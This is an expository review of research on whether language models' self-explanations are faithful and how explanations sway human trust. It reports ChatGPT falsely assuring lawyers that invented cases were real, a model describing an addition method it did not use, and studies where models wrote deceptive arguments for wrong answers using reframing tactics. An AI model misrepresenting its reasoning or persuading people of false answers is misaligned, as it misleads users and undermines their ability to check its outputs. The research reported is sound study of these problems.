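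Earlier scores accounted for this by measuring the correlation between a word's influence and its appearance in the explanation. Siegel and colleagues found that these scores favour short explanations simply because influential words are rare. On one set of questions, only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen's answer. Mentioning uninfluential words therefore lowers a long explanation's score more than omitting influential ones lowers a short explanation's score. Siegel and colleagues instead ask each model for explanations of several lengths and combine the results into a score between 0.5 and 1, where 0.5 means the explanations carry no information about which words mattered.

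Within each family of models, larger ones scored higher, and scores rose with accuracy on the questions. This is more encouraging than the earlier finding in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) that faithfulness varied too much by model and task for self-explanations to be generally trusted. However, Siegel and colleagues used common-sense questions, on which an accurate model's real reasons are probably ones people would approve of. They warn that the results may not hold when a model has an incentive to hide its reasons. Their check is also lenient, because an explanation passes if it contains the word, even if it gets the word's role wrong.

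Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object to the whole approach. The same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, and a change as trivial as a missing comma can alter the answer. Models also sometimes answer from what they learned in training and ignore the input. For example, they may still label a review positive or negative after a researcher has removed every word that expresses a feeling. Siegel and colleagues avoided the randomness by making the models always choose the most probable next word, but the objection about trivial changes still applies. If "greyish" changed the answer for no reason connected with its meaning, it is hard to say what a faithful explanation would have been, except perhaps that the answer was unstable.

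A user can also ask the model to propose the change. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) told ten models to make the smallest edit to an input that would change their own answer, then checked whether the answer changed. Larger models were much more likely to succeed. The researchers recommend checking each such explanation rather than assuming it is reliable.

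To run a test like this, the user can choose a case in which the rival senses of inflation lead to different answers. She might ask, in a new conversation, "Inflation was 3% last year and is 3% now. Have prices changed?" A model that treats inflation as the level of prices should answer that they haven't, while one that treats it as a rate should answer that they rose by 3%. The result suggests which sense the model is using without her having to trust its account of itself.

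### Dividing an answer among the parts of a prompt

Prompt attribution extends this idea to several parts of a prompt at once. The difficulty is that the parts can interact, so the effect of one depends on which others are present. Suppose a researcher asks a model how much prices have risen over the past year and may include news about food prices, energy prices or both:

| News in the prompt | Model's answer |
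|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Food only | 6% |
| Energy only | 4% |
| Food and energy | 11% |

Together, the two pieces of news add 9 points. If the researcher adds food first, it contributes 4 points (from 2 to 6) and energy contributes the other 5. If she adds energy first, it contributes only 2, and food contributes 7. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, is the average over the possible orders:

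food = (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5 points

energy = (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 points

These sum to 9, as they should. Removing one piece at a time from the full prompt would give 7 points for food and 5 for energy, which sum to 12 because both include the interaction.

In *Inflation attitudes of large language models*, a Bank of England working paper, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2026) applied this rule to a simulated version of the Bank's household survey. They used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose training text ended in September 2021, so it had no knowledge of the 2022 surge in British inflation. Each prompt described a person from the real survey by characteristics such as age, income and housing, and gave recent inflation figures for food (17%), restaurants and cafés (9.8%), energy (88%) and everything else (5%). It then asked how prices had changed over the past 12 months. The model had to choose from a list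 of ranges and give no explanation.

The researchers treated food and restaurants as one piece, which left three pieces. They ran the prompt with every combination of pieces set to their real figures or to zero. Three pieces can be added in six orders. Energy comes first in two of them, last in two, and in the middle in two, once after food and once after the piece for everything else. Its Shapley value is the average of its contributions across the six orders.

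The results can be compared with what each piece contributed to actual inflation, which is roughly its share of the basket times its own inflation rate:

| | Share of the basket | Approximate contribution to actual inflation | Contribution to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 17% | 2.4 points | 6.2 points |
| Energy | 4% | 3.6 points | 2.8 points |
| Everything else | 79% | 3.9 points | 1.8 points |

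The model gave food far too much weight and most of the basket too little. Households also overreact to food prices, so this might make the model better at imitating survey respondents but less useful as a guide to inflation. The news about energy added only 1.7 points when the other figures were at their long-run averages, so it had more effect when food inflation was also high.

Anesti and colleagues then varied one figure at a time. The model's answers hardly changed when inflation in "everything else" was between 0% and 2%, but rose steadily above that. At very high rates of food inflation, a further increase did not always raise its answer. They concluded that the model had no consistent concept of consumer price inflation, which a fluent definition of the term from the same model would not have revealed.

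The researchers tested one old model and don't claim that others behave the same way. They had to use an old one because newer models had learned about the surge from later text. The method shows that food had a large influence but not why. The cause could be text by people who worry about food prices, or something else. The shares also depend on the comparison chosen, which here is a world where the other prices don't rise at all. The number of combinations doubles with every piece, from 8 for three pieces to over a million for 20, so exact results take a lot of computation when every word is a piece. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), a study of simulated survey answers, goes word by word and reports each word's Shapley value beside the effect of simply removing the word.

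### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability, unlike the methods described so far, examines the model's computation. Researchers try to work out how the parts of a network combine to produce an output. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built a simplified stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with components that are easier to interpret than the original's. For a given prompt, they traced which components influenced which others. They then tested their findings by suppressing or boosting the corresponding activity in the real model to see whether its output changed as predicted.

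Researchers gave a language model the prompt 36 + 59. Inside the model, one path estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in school.

That explanation is a sound argument for 95, but it is not faithful. The mismatch makes sense because the model learned to explain arithmetic from text people had written, while its own method of adding developed during training. Similarly, a model might give the textbook definition of inflation but compute its answers some other way, much as the Bank of England's results suggest for GPT-3.5.

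This kind of evidence is the most direct and the hardest to get. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding what the model did with a few dozen words could take hours. Getting this evidence also requires access to the neural network, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

Afroogh and colleagues add that an explanation that matched a network in every detail would be as complicated as the network, so any explanation short enough to read has to leave things out. They conclude that researchers should put less effort into explaining opaque models to users and more into having experts verify what the models produce. That seems right for the question about prices, because a complete map of the computation behind the "yes" would still not show whether goods cost more than a year ago.

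### Can a model report on itself?

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that failures like the addition example should be expected whenever a model explains itself. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts more text, just as it did for the answer. A real account of how the model produced the answer would have to draw on facts about its training data, its parameters or its activity at the time. If the model has no access to those facts when it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt doesn't help. Although the explanation may then affect the answer, the model still has no access to those facts.

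Sarkar calls these texts "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they appear to describe. His example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief with court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were. He thinks such text can still help users reflect on an answer, provided the chatbot presents it as arguments for and against and adds a disclaimer that it can't explain its own behaviour.

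The "if" condition in this argument may not hold. As a language model writes, it uses the internal activity it computed for earlier words as well as the words themselves. Some trace of how it reached the answer could therefore be available when it writes the explanation. Experiments can test whether models use that trace.

Two experiments suggest that language models can sometimes report on their own internal states. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. A model predicted itself better than a second model did, even when the second had trained on records of the first one's behaviour. This worked only on simple tasks. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added the pattern of activity for a particular concept to a model's network and asked the model whether it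 noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, which is too often to be chance but too rarely for such reports to be reliable.

Neither experiment looked at ordinary explanations. Mayne and colleagues did, on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Their test goes like this:

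1. A model decides whether a patient has heart disease, say, and explains its decision.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the decision but not the explanation. It predicts what the first model will decide about a similar patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age.
3. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation.
4. The researchers compare both predictions with what the first model actually decides.

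The score is the improvement as a share of the greatest possible improvement:

score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy goes from 70% to 79%, the predictor has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, and the score is 0.3. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases on subjects from diabetes to income. So the explanations helped for every model, but even the best explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable, because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. But for the two models the researchers checked, a perfect predictor would have scored 0.78 and 0.91, compared with actual scores of about 0.35.

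Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The scores fell slightly, for example from 0.36 to 0.32 for the GPT-5 family and from 0.35 to 0.33 for Gemma 3. The Gemma models write no reasoning trace, so the advantage of their own explanations can't come from rereading one and seems to reflect a small amount of real self-knowledge.

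Sarkar's claim that models cannot explain themselves is therefore too strong as a general rule, but the same figures support much of what he says. Another model, with no access to the first one's workings, could provide about nine tenths of the benefit. Explanations may help mainly because models that learned from similar text tend to decide on similar grounds. If so, a good explanation describes how such models usually decide, and only to a small extent what this one did.

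Explanations can also mislead. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong prediction. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Scores were lowest on such moral dilemmas, at 0.06 on average, and highest on diabetes, at 0.43. All of these tasks had only two possible answers, and the predictors were models, so the scores don't measure how much a person would learn from a free-form reply about inflation.

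Herrewijnen and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They consider self-explanations convincing but "questionably faithful", and suggest using them as arguments for people to evaluate. For instance, a model could set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. This suggestion seems to conflict with their claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Their opinion paper reports no experiment of its own.

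Whether the claim holds depends on what the reader uses the explanation for. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason, but actually based the decision on the applicant's postcode. The applicant could find a better-paid job, apply again and still be rejected. She needed a faithful explanation because she wanted to change what the model would do. The user who asked about prices has no such aim, so a sound argument is enough for her.

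### Faithful and true

Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, while truth is a relation between a statement and the world. Each can be present without the other, as four possible replies to the question "Inflation fell from 8% to 3%. Are prices lower than a year ago?" show:

| | Right answer: no | Wrong answer: yes |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful explanation** | The model uses inflation as a rate and explains that prices rose by another 3%. | The model uses inflation as the level of prices and reports this: "I took inflation to mean how expensive goods are, so a lower figure means lower prices." |
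| **Unfaithful explanation** | The user mentioned that her economics teacher thinks prices are up, and this decided the answer. The model explains it with the $100 basket and leaves out the teacher. | The user wrote "prices have fallen, haven't they?", and this decided the answer. The model explains it with interest rates and shops cutting prices. |

A researcher who tested only for faithfulness would give a full score to the reply that took inflation to mean the level of prices. "Inflation means how expensive goods are" is false in economics, but it accurately reports the definition the model used. It is also useful, because anyone who knows the usual meaning of the word can spot the mistake. The other wrong reply is harder to deal with, because refuting its claim about shops would not show the user that her own wording caused the error.

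The reply with the basket would fail the hint test, but she would still be right to believe it. She can't tell from the chat window whether an explanation is faithful, but she can check that $100 plus 3% is $103.

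## Judging the answer from its explanation alone

The user can redo the sum about the $100 basket herself, but most explanations also contain claims she can't work out, such as what the central bank did or why shops cut their prices. If she looks nothing up, she has to judge the answer by how convincing the text is. Researchers have measured how well people judge answers by showing them right and wrong ones, with and without explanations.

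### With and without an explanation

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 American adults eight factual questions each. Every question had two possible answers and came with a response from "Theta". The researchers described Theta as a prototype similar to ChatGPT, but they had prepared all the responses in advance. Participants could open links in the responses but could not search the web, and nobody told them whether an answer was right.

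The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to three sources. Each participant saw each of the eight combinations once, so Theta was right half the time. The explanations were one-paragraph supporting arguments, which the researchers got by asking ChatGPT why the right answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct.

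To find questions that people could not answer from memory, the researchers drafted 32 from books of surprising facts, tried them on 50 people and kept the 12 that fewer than half answered correctly. Guessing would get half of them right, so most people's first idea about these questions is wrong. One asks whether gorillas have twice as many hairs per square inch as humans. They don't. The density is similar, but gorilla hair is coarser and longer.

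| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Accuracy when Theta was wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Accuracy over right and wrong answers | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Confidence when Theta was right, out of 7 | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
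| Confidence when Theta was wrong, out of 7 | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |

Without sources, an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 4.6 points. When Theta was wrong, people who saw an explanation were more confident and less accurate than people who saw only the answer. With this many participants, the 4.6-point difference could be chance. But across all wrong answers, with and without sources, explanations raised agreement from 73.2% to 79.9%, which is less likely to be chance.

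Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer. Without sources, explanations for right and wrong answers scored almost the same, 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7. Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from about two thirds to 28%, whether Theta was right or wrong.

The study's main finding is that explanations increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 44.5% without explanations to 47.7% with them. Because Theta was right half the time, participants would have scored 50% by accepting every answer or, on average, by guessing at random. They did worse because the wrong answers were more believable. When they saw only the answer, they accepted 78.2% of the wrong ones and 67.2% of the right ones. Explanations narrowed this gap, but this is weak evidence that they helped people tell right answers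 from wrong ones, because agreement with right answers had more room to rise and the 3.2-point gain in accuracy is within the range of chance.

How much an explanation helps or hurts depends on how often the model is right. Suppose Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had reacted to right and wrong answers as they did in the experiment. Their accuracy would have been 0.9 × 67.2% + 0.1 × 21.8% = 62.7% with the answer only and 72.1% with an explanation, compared with 90% for someone who accepted every answer. An explanation that merely persuades people will make them more accurate if the model is usually right, even though they are no better at spotting its errors.

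Without an explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by about 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. They were the only feature that improved both. When an explanation came with the sources, most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers disappeared, and that agreement went back up to 76.9%.

People opened a link in only about a quarter of the responses that had links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened one and 45 always did. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of that difference may come from other differences between people who open links and people who don't. Nearly two thirds of those who opened a link still got the question wrong, even though the pages were real and relevant and mostly contained accurate information.

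The user might instead ask the chatbot to explain itself further. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 16 people each used ChatGPT to answer three questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and people accepted the wrong answer in nine of them. They then repeated the questions with suggested prompts such as "Explain step by step" and "Explain why your answer may be wrong". In 44 of 47 cases they gave the same final answer as before. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the extra text seems to have affected people's confidence more than their answers. Nine of the 16 also thought ChatGPT's responses described, at least to some degree, how it had reached its answers, which is a mistake for the reasons given in the previous section.

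### When an explanation contradicts itself

A reader who knows nothing about the subject can still notice that two statements can't both be true. One of Theta's wrong answers was that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The explanation gave Brazil's population as over 213 million and the continent's as around 430 million:

two thirds of 430 million = 287 million

213 / 430 = 49.5%

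The reader has a reason to look further even if she doesn't know whether the population figures are correct. If they are, the answer is wrong, and if they aren't, the explanation fails to support it.

Two more of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One claimed that skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. The other claimed all mammals except the platypus bear live young, but then mentioned that echidnas lay eggs. Kim and colleagues found no contradictions in the 12 explanations for right answers.

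People accepted 83.3% of wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, 73.2% when there was no explanation, and 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself. So a contradiction did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of having an explanation, although the researchers thought most readers would be able to spot the problem in such short, non-technical texts.

The contradictions arose by accident and only in three questions, so something else about those questions may have made people more doubtful. Some participants may already have known about echidnas. But several participants described the contradictions themselves, and one wrote in the box for follow-up questions that 213 isn't two thirds of 430.

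The other nine explanations for wrong answers gave no such clue. The one about gorillas put human hair density at 1,000 to 2,000 hairs per square inch and gorilla hair density at about 3,000 to 4,000, and added that dense fur keeps gorillas warm. The numbers fit the claim, the reason is sensible, and no part of the explanation contradicts another.

The reply about prices is like this too, because it uses the wrong sense of inflation throughout. Even its arithmetic fits that sense. If 8% and 3% meant that prices were 8% and then 3% above a starting level of 100, they would have fallen from 108 to 103, which is a drop of 4.6%, or "about 5%". The user could have noticed a contradiction only if the reply had also said, for example, that the average shopping bill had gone up.

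A less obvious fault than a contradiction is that the reasons could all be true and still not establish the answer. Another of Theta's wrong answers was that more people have visited the moon than the deepest part of the Mariana Trench. Theta cited twelve astronauts and "fewer than 20" people who had reached the bottom of the trench. Fewer than 20 could be 19, so these figures don't show which place has had more visitors.

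### Explanations written to defend a wrong answer

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people notice such gaps and how much an explanation adds to a bare verdict. An explanation counted as deceptive if it argued that a true statement was false or that a false one was true. GPT-3 wrote the explanations by continuing the words "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because", whichever was correct. The researchers then selected the more relevant ones, which left 28 news headlines, each with one honest explanation and one deceptive one.

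The 589 participants each rated 20 statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating they saw a verdict from an AI system and could change their minds. Some participants saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw a reason. The main results come from the participants who rated headlines.

| | Effect of a wrong verdict | Further effect of a deceptive explanation |
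|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | +0.71 points | +0.32 points |
| Belief in true headlines | −1.72 points | −0.72 points |

As in the experiment with Theta, the explanation made people's judgments less accurate, but the verdict lowered their accuracy more than twice as much. Many participants evidently followed a system that gave no reasons, so a user who learned to ignore bad arguments could still be misled by the "yes" at the top of the reply.

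Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that falsehoods may be more novel or stir more emotion. The difference may instead come from the limits of the rating scale, since someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison with bare verdicts.

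To study gaps in reasoning, the researchers sorted the explanations by whether the verdict would have to be true if the explanation were true. People believed a false headline 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation failed this test than when it passed. That difference is about as large as the whole extra effect of adding an explanation. For true headlines, the difference was not statistically significant. So readers respond, at least some of the time, to whether the reasons support the conclusion, and this is the best evidence that people read the explanations as arguments.

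It is less clear who resists deceptive explanations. Participants who did well on a short test of resisting tempting wrong answers were no better protected. Those who thought they knew a lot about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, but participants rated their knowledge after rating the headline, so the explanation itself may have made some of them feel well informed.

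GPT-3 was already an old model when the study came out, and newer ones write more convincingly. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) asked three somewhat later models to defend the second-best answer to 500 common-sense questions. Online workers rated how convincing each answer was from 1 to 5, before and after reading the defence. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4, but only from 3.66 to 3.72 for Claude and from 3.74 to 3.84 for ChatGPT. The starting averages differ so much that the groups of workers probably used the scale differently, so ranking the models is risky.

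They also used a version of GPT-4 to label the persuasive tactics in the explanations. In one set of problems, which asked whether one sentence follows from another, it found some reframing of the question in over 90% of the explanations. For example, one text describes two boys in shorts and sandals throwing pebbles into water. The second sentence, that two boys are throwing pebbles into water, plainly follows. GPT-4, told to argue that the matter was open, instead addressed whether the second sentence was a full summary, writing that it was accurate but left out details such as the boys' clothes.

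The same thing happens when a question about the level of prices gets an answer about the rate. A reader who has forgotten the exact question will find nothing wrong with the argument. The 90% is limited evidence, though, because the prompts told the models to convince an audience, and Ajwani and colleagues did not count the same tactics in explanations of right answers, where they may be just as common. They also did not test which tactics changed people's minds.

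### Why explanations persuade

The usual account is that people who lack the time or knowledge to assess an argument judge it by surface features. Three come up repeatedly in the research: how fluently the text reads, how complete it seems, and the presence of an explanation, which people may take as a sign that the system is competent. Their effects are hard to separate because all three are normally present when a model explains its answer.

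Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on fluency as a shortcut for judging answers, but language models produce fluent text whether or not it is true. Kim and colleagues' experiment compared a fluent explanation with no explanation, so it can't show how much the fluency mattered. Measuring that would require comparing the fluent explanation with one that has the same content in clumsy prose.

**Completeness.** Psychologists have found that people favour longer and more detailed explanations. One of the 16 people in the think-aloud study said they could rely on ChatGPT more when it explained more. Developers also train models on people's ratings of responses, so if raters prefer detail, training would make responses more detailed. Kim and colleagues did not vary the amount of detail. Danry and colleagues checked that their honest and deceptive explanations were similar in length, reading level,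 sentiment and subjectivity, so those features can't explain why the deceptive ones had more effect. They may still partly explain why both kinds had an effect.

The mere presence of an explanation or links probably makes an answer more persuasive, but the results for Brazil and for false headlines suggest that content matters too. If only presence mattered, a self-contradictory explanation would persuade as well as a consistent one, and a reason that didn't support the verdict would work as well as one that did. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and others, in which people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even an empty one. With right answers and no explanation, adding links raised confidence from 4.55 to 5.50, even though people opened a link in only 28% of those cases. Some participants wrote that the links alone made an answer more credible.

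The times in the same experiment suggest that people did not study the explanations closely. A text of around 100 words takes about 25 seconds to read at an ordinary pace. Yet when no sources were given, an explanation added only about two seconds to the average time people spent on a right answer and about ten seconds on a wrong one. They may have skimmed the explanation, or read it and spent less time thinking for themselves. They may also have saved time by writing fewer follow-up questions, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

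Part of the effect may also come from distrust of answers that lack an explanation. In the final questionnaire, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and one complained that single-sentence answers "felt incomplete". Chatbots almost always explain their answers, so a bare "yes" looks odd. If people distrust such answers, an experiment of this kind measures that distrust as well as the persuasive effect of a normal response.

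### Parts that can be checked

A bare "yes" to the question about prices gives the user nothing to examine, whereas the explanation gives her a definition, a story about interest rates and a sum. Explanations help people catch errors when they already have everything they need to check parts like these.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GRAPHIONALE*, had a model write arguments for right and wrong answers to logic puzzles, and two people checked each argument for faults. In the 60 arguments for wrong answers, they found false or invented evidence in 43%, a wrong conclusion drawn from good evidence in 50%, and a missing constraint in 17%. They found almost none of these faults in the 120 arguments for right answers. An attentive reader could therefore have learned a good deal about whether an answer was right from the argument alone.

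The researchers then tested whether the layout of an argument helps ordinary readers. They presented the same content either as organised text or as a graph, in which boxes held short statements and coloured lines marked support or objection. The 204 participants each answered 15 puzzles, read an argument about each one and could then revise their answer. Five of the 15 arguments defended a wrong answer. Some participants had verbal puzzles, such as using a list of sightings to work out when someone could have gone to the park, and others had to find the missing picture in a grid of shapes.

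On the verbal puzzles, people who saw the graph followed the wrong arguments less often than people who saw text, by 14 percentage points. The difference was 20 points on hard puzzles, and the graph didn't help on easy ones. On the picture puzzles, people who saw the graph corrected the model's errors less often, by 23 points, and rejected more right answers. Wang and colleagues think the results differed because a graph of statements matches the structure of a verbal argument, whereas someone checking a claim about shapes has to go back and forth between the boxes and the picture. Participants asked for highlights on the picture itself.

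People preferred the less effective format for both kinds of puzzle, so a company that chose the format by asking its users would have chosen wrongly. People with verbal puzzles liked the graph less than the text and found it took more effort, while people with picture puzzles found the graph more engaging and more helpful.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found a similar mismatch among six formats for showing the steps to an answer. GPT-5 solved each problem in all six formats, and the researchers planted one error in some of the solutions. Fifty people recruited in university classes then had to say whether a solution contained an error and, if so, where.

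| Format | Named as favourite | Saw an error in a correct solution | Found the planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain steps in order | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Steps, chosen by vote among several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template applied to the problem | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

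People liked a plan followed by a solution best, but they found the error in that format only 57% of the time. Plain steps did best on both measures. When asked which format made errors easiest to locate, people most often chose the series of smaller problems, but that was also where they most often saw errors that weren't there.

Each participant looked for errors in only one problem, so every percentage is based on a few dozen judgements at most, and a handful of people could account for the difference between 7.7% and 20.8%. Participants also saw six solutions to the same problem, some of them correct, so they could compare a faulty solution with the others. Because the researchers inserted errors into otherwise correct solutions, the study measures how well people find a bad step when they are looking for one. Users who have just read a confident reply are usually not looking for errors,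 and people tend to check only when it takes little effort.

Still, 95.5% is far from the results with Theta, where people who saw an explanation but no sources accepted 83% of the wrong answers. The tasks differ in many ways, but it probably matters a great deal that many of the errors Lim and colleagues planted were in arithmetic or logic, so a reader could find them by redoing the step. Readers can't check a fact such as a gorilla's hair density that way.

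In the explanation about prices, the user can check on the spot that going from 108 to 103 is a fall of about 5%. That arithmetic is right, which may well make her trust the rest. But the definition of inflation is wrong, and she can't test it by rereading the reply. If the chatbot had also argued against its own answer, she might have learned of another definition, but she would still have needed information from outside the reply to decide between them.

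## Bringing in context from outside the answer

The user would see the error in the reply about prices at once if she knew the usual definition of inflation or looked it up. In general, a reader can check an explanation only against something she already knows or can find out elsewhere.

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI system's answer only to the extent that it lets her verify whether the answer is correct.

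### What makes an answer checkable

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. If an AI system claims that a maze has a way out, a person who doubts the claim has to solve the maze herself. If the system also draws the route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems, where finding a solution may take exponentially long but checking one is quick. For example, it may be very hard to colour a large network with three colours so that no two linked points match, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once.

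Most explanations are not like the drawn route. Suppose a system has to decide whether a film review is positive, and highlights the phrases that influenced it most. Highlighted praise for the special effects looks reassuring, but the review ends by calling the film terrible, and the reader learns this only by reading the whole review. Highlights work better for a question about where Albert Einstein was born. If the system marks the sentence in a biography that gives his birthplace as Ulm, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone, provided they trust the biography.

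Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five the person and the AI system together did better than either did alone. In the other 24, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and the two together did better than either alone in only three. In those three, they also did better when people saw only the answer and a confidence score, so the explanation may have added nothing. The results fit the theory closely, but Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results when they did.

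An answer can be right even when its explanation is wrong. If the route drawn through the maze crosses a wall, the explanation is wrong, but there may be another way out. Similarly, a user who spots the false definition of inflation has lost a reason to believe that prices fell, but she hasn't yet learned that they rose.

Suppose the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest. A route to one exit is no longer enough, because the other two might be nearer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit, though they did not test this. Similarly, if a chatbot recommends a savings account because it "beats inflation", the user also needs the interest rates on the other accounts, because one of them might be higher.

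Finally, the reader must know enough to recognise a correct solution. Fok and Weld take a list of conditions for this from research on how groups solve problems. People need a shared vocabulary or mathematical system and enough information to solve the problem. Those who can't solve it must know enough to recognise a solution, and whoever has the solution must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it. The exchange about prices lacks a shared vocabulary, because the newspaper and the chatbot use "inflation" in different senses and the user may not realise this.

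### The effort of checking

Even when people can check an answer, they may not bother. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit. They can accept an AI system's answer with no effort, work out the answer themselves, or use the explanation to check it. In many earlier studies, the explanation saved no work. For example, reading a model's argument about a passage can take as much effort as reading the passage.

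They tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits, only one of which was real. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw a highlighted route, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. In mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong suggestion. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted wrong suggestions less often. A small maze is easy to solve without the route, so the route saves little effort there.

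Explanations also reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow. A highlighted line, for instance, takes less effort to follow than written directions such as "left, up, right, up". People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money. So overreliance depends partly on circumstances that a designer or user can change.

A user can roughly estimate whether a check is worth her time. Suppose answers of a certain kind are wrong 10% of the time, a check would catch four out of five errors, and acting on a wrong answer would cost her $500. On average the check saves her 0.1 × 0.8 × $500 = $40, which may be worth ten minutes. If she is only curious about prices, the check saves her almost nothing, and she may reasonably skip it. The 10% is the weak point in this estimate, because she seldom knows how often such answers are wrong.

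A later experiment seems to contradict the maze results. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) found that explanations reduced overreliance when decisions were easy but not when they were hard. Their 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple classifier suggested a profession, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that counted most for and against it. The analysis covered 14 biographies for which the classifier's suggestion was wrong.

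Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no suggestion:

difficulty = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular profession, and 0.2 is the share expected if everyone guessed at random among the five professions. If 90% chose the same profession, the difficulty is about 0.13, and if only half did, it is about 0.63. On easy biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people without them. This advantage shrank as difficulty rose and disappeared for the hardest biographies. The evidence for this pattern is modest, since it only just reached statistical significance for agreement with wrong suggestions and did not reach it for accuracy.

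The tasks in the two experiments are hard in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of work to solve, but it has one solution that anyone can recognise, and a drawn route removes most of that work. A biography that could describe either a physician or a surgeon leaves the reader unsure however hard she tries, and highlighting words she has already read doesn't resolve the ambiguity. An explanation therefore seems to help when it saves effort and the reader can recognise the right answer once she sees it.

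By that standard, the reply about prices is easy to check for a user who knows what inflation means, but other users can't check it from the reply alone. Zhang and colleagues also counted a decision as easy if people agreed on the wrong answer. A user who is sure that lower inflation means lower prices would find the question easy too and see no reason to look anything up.

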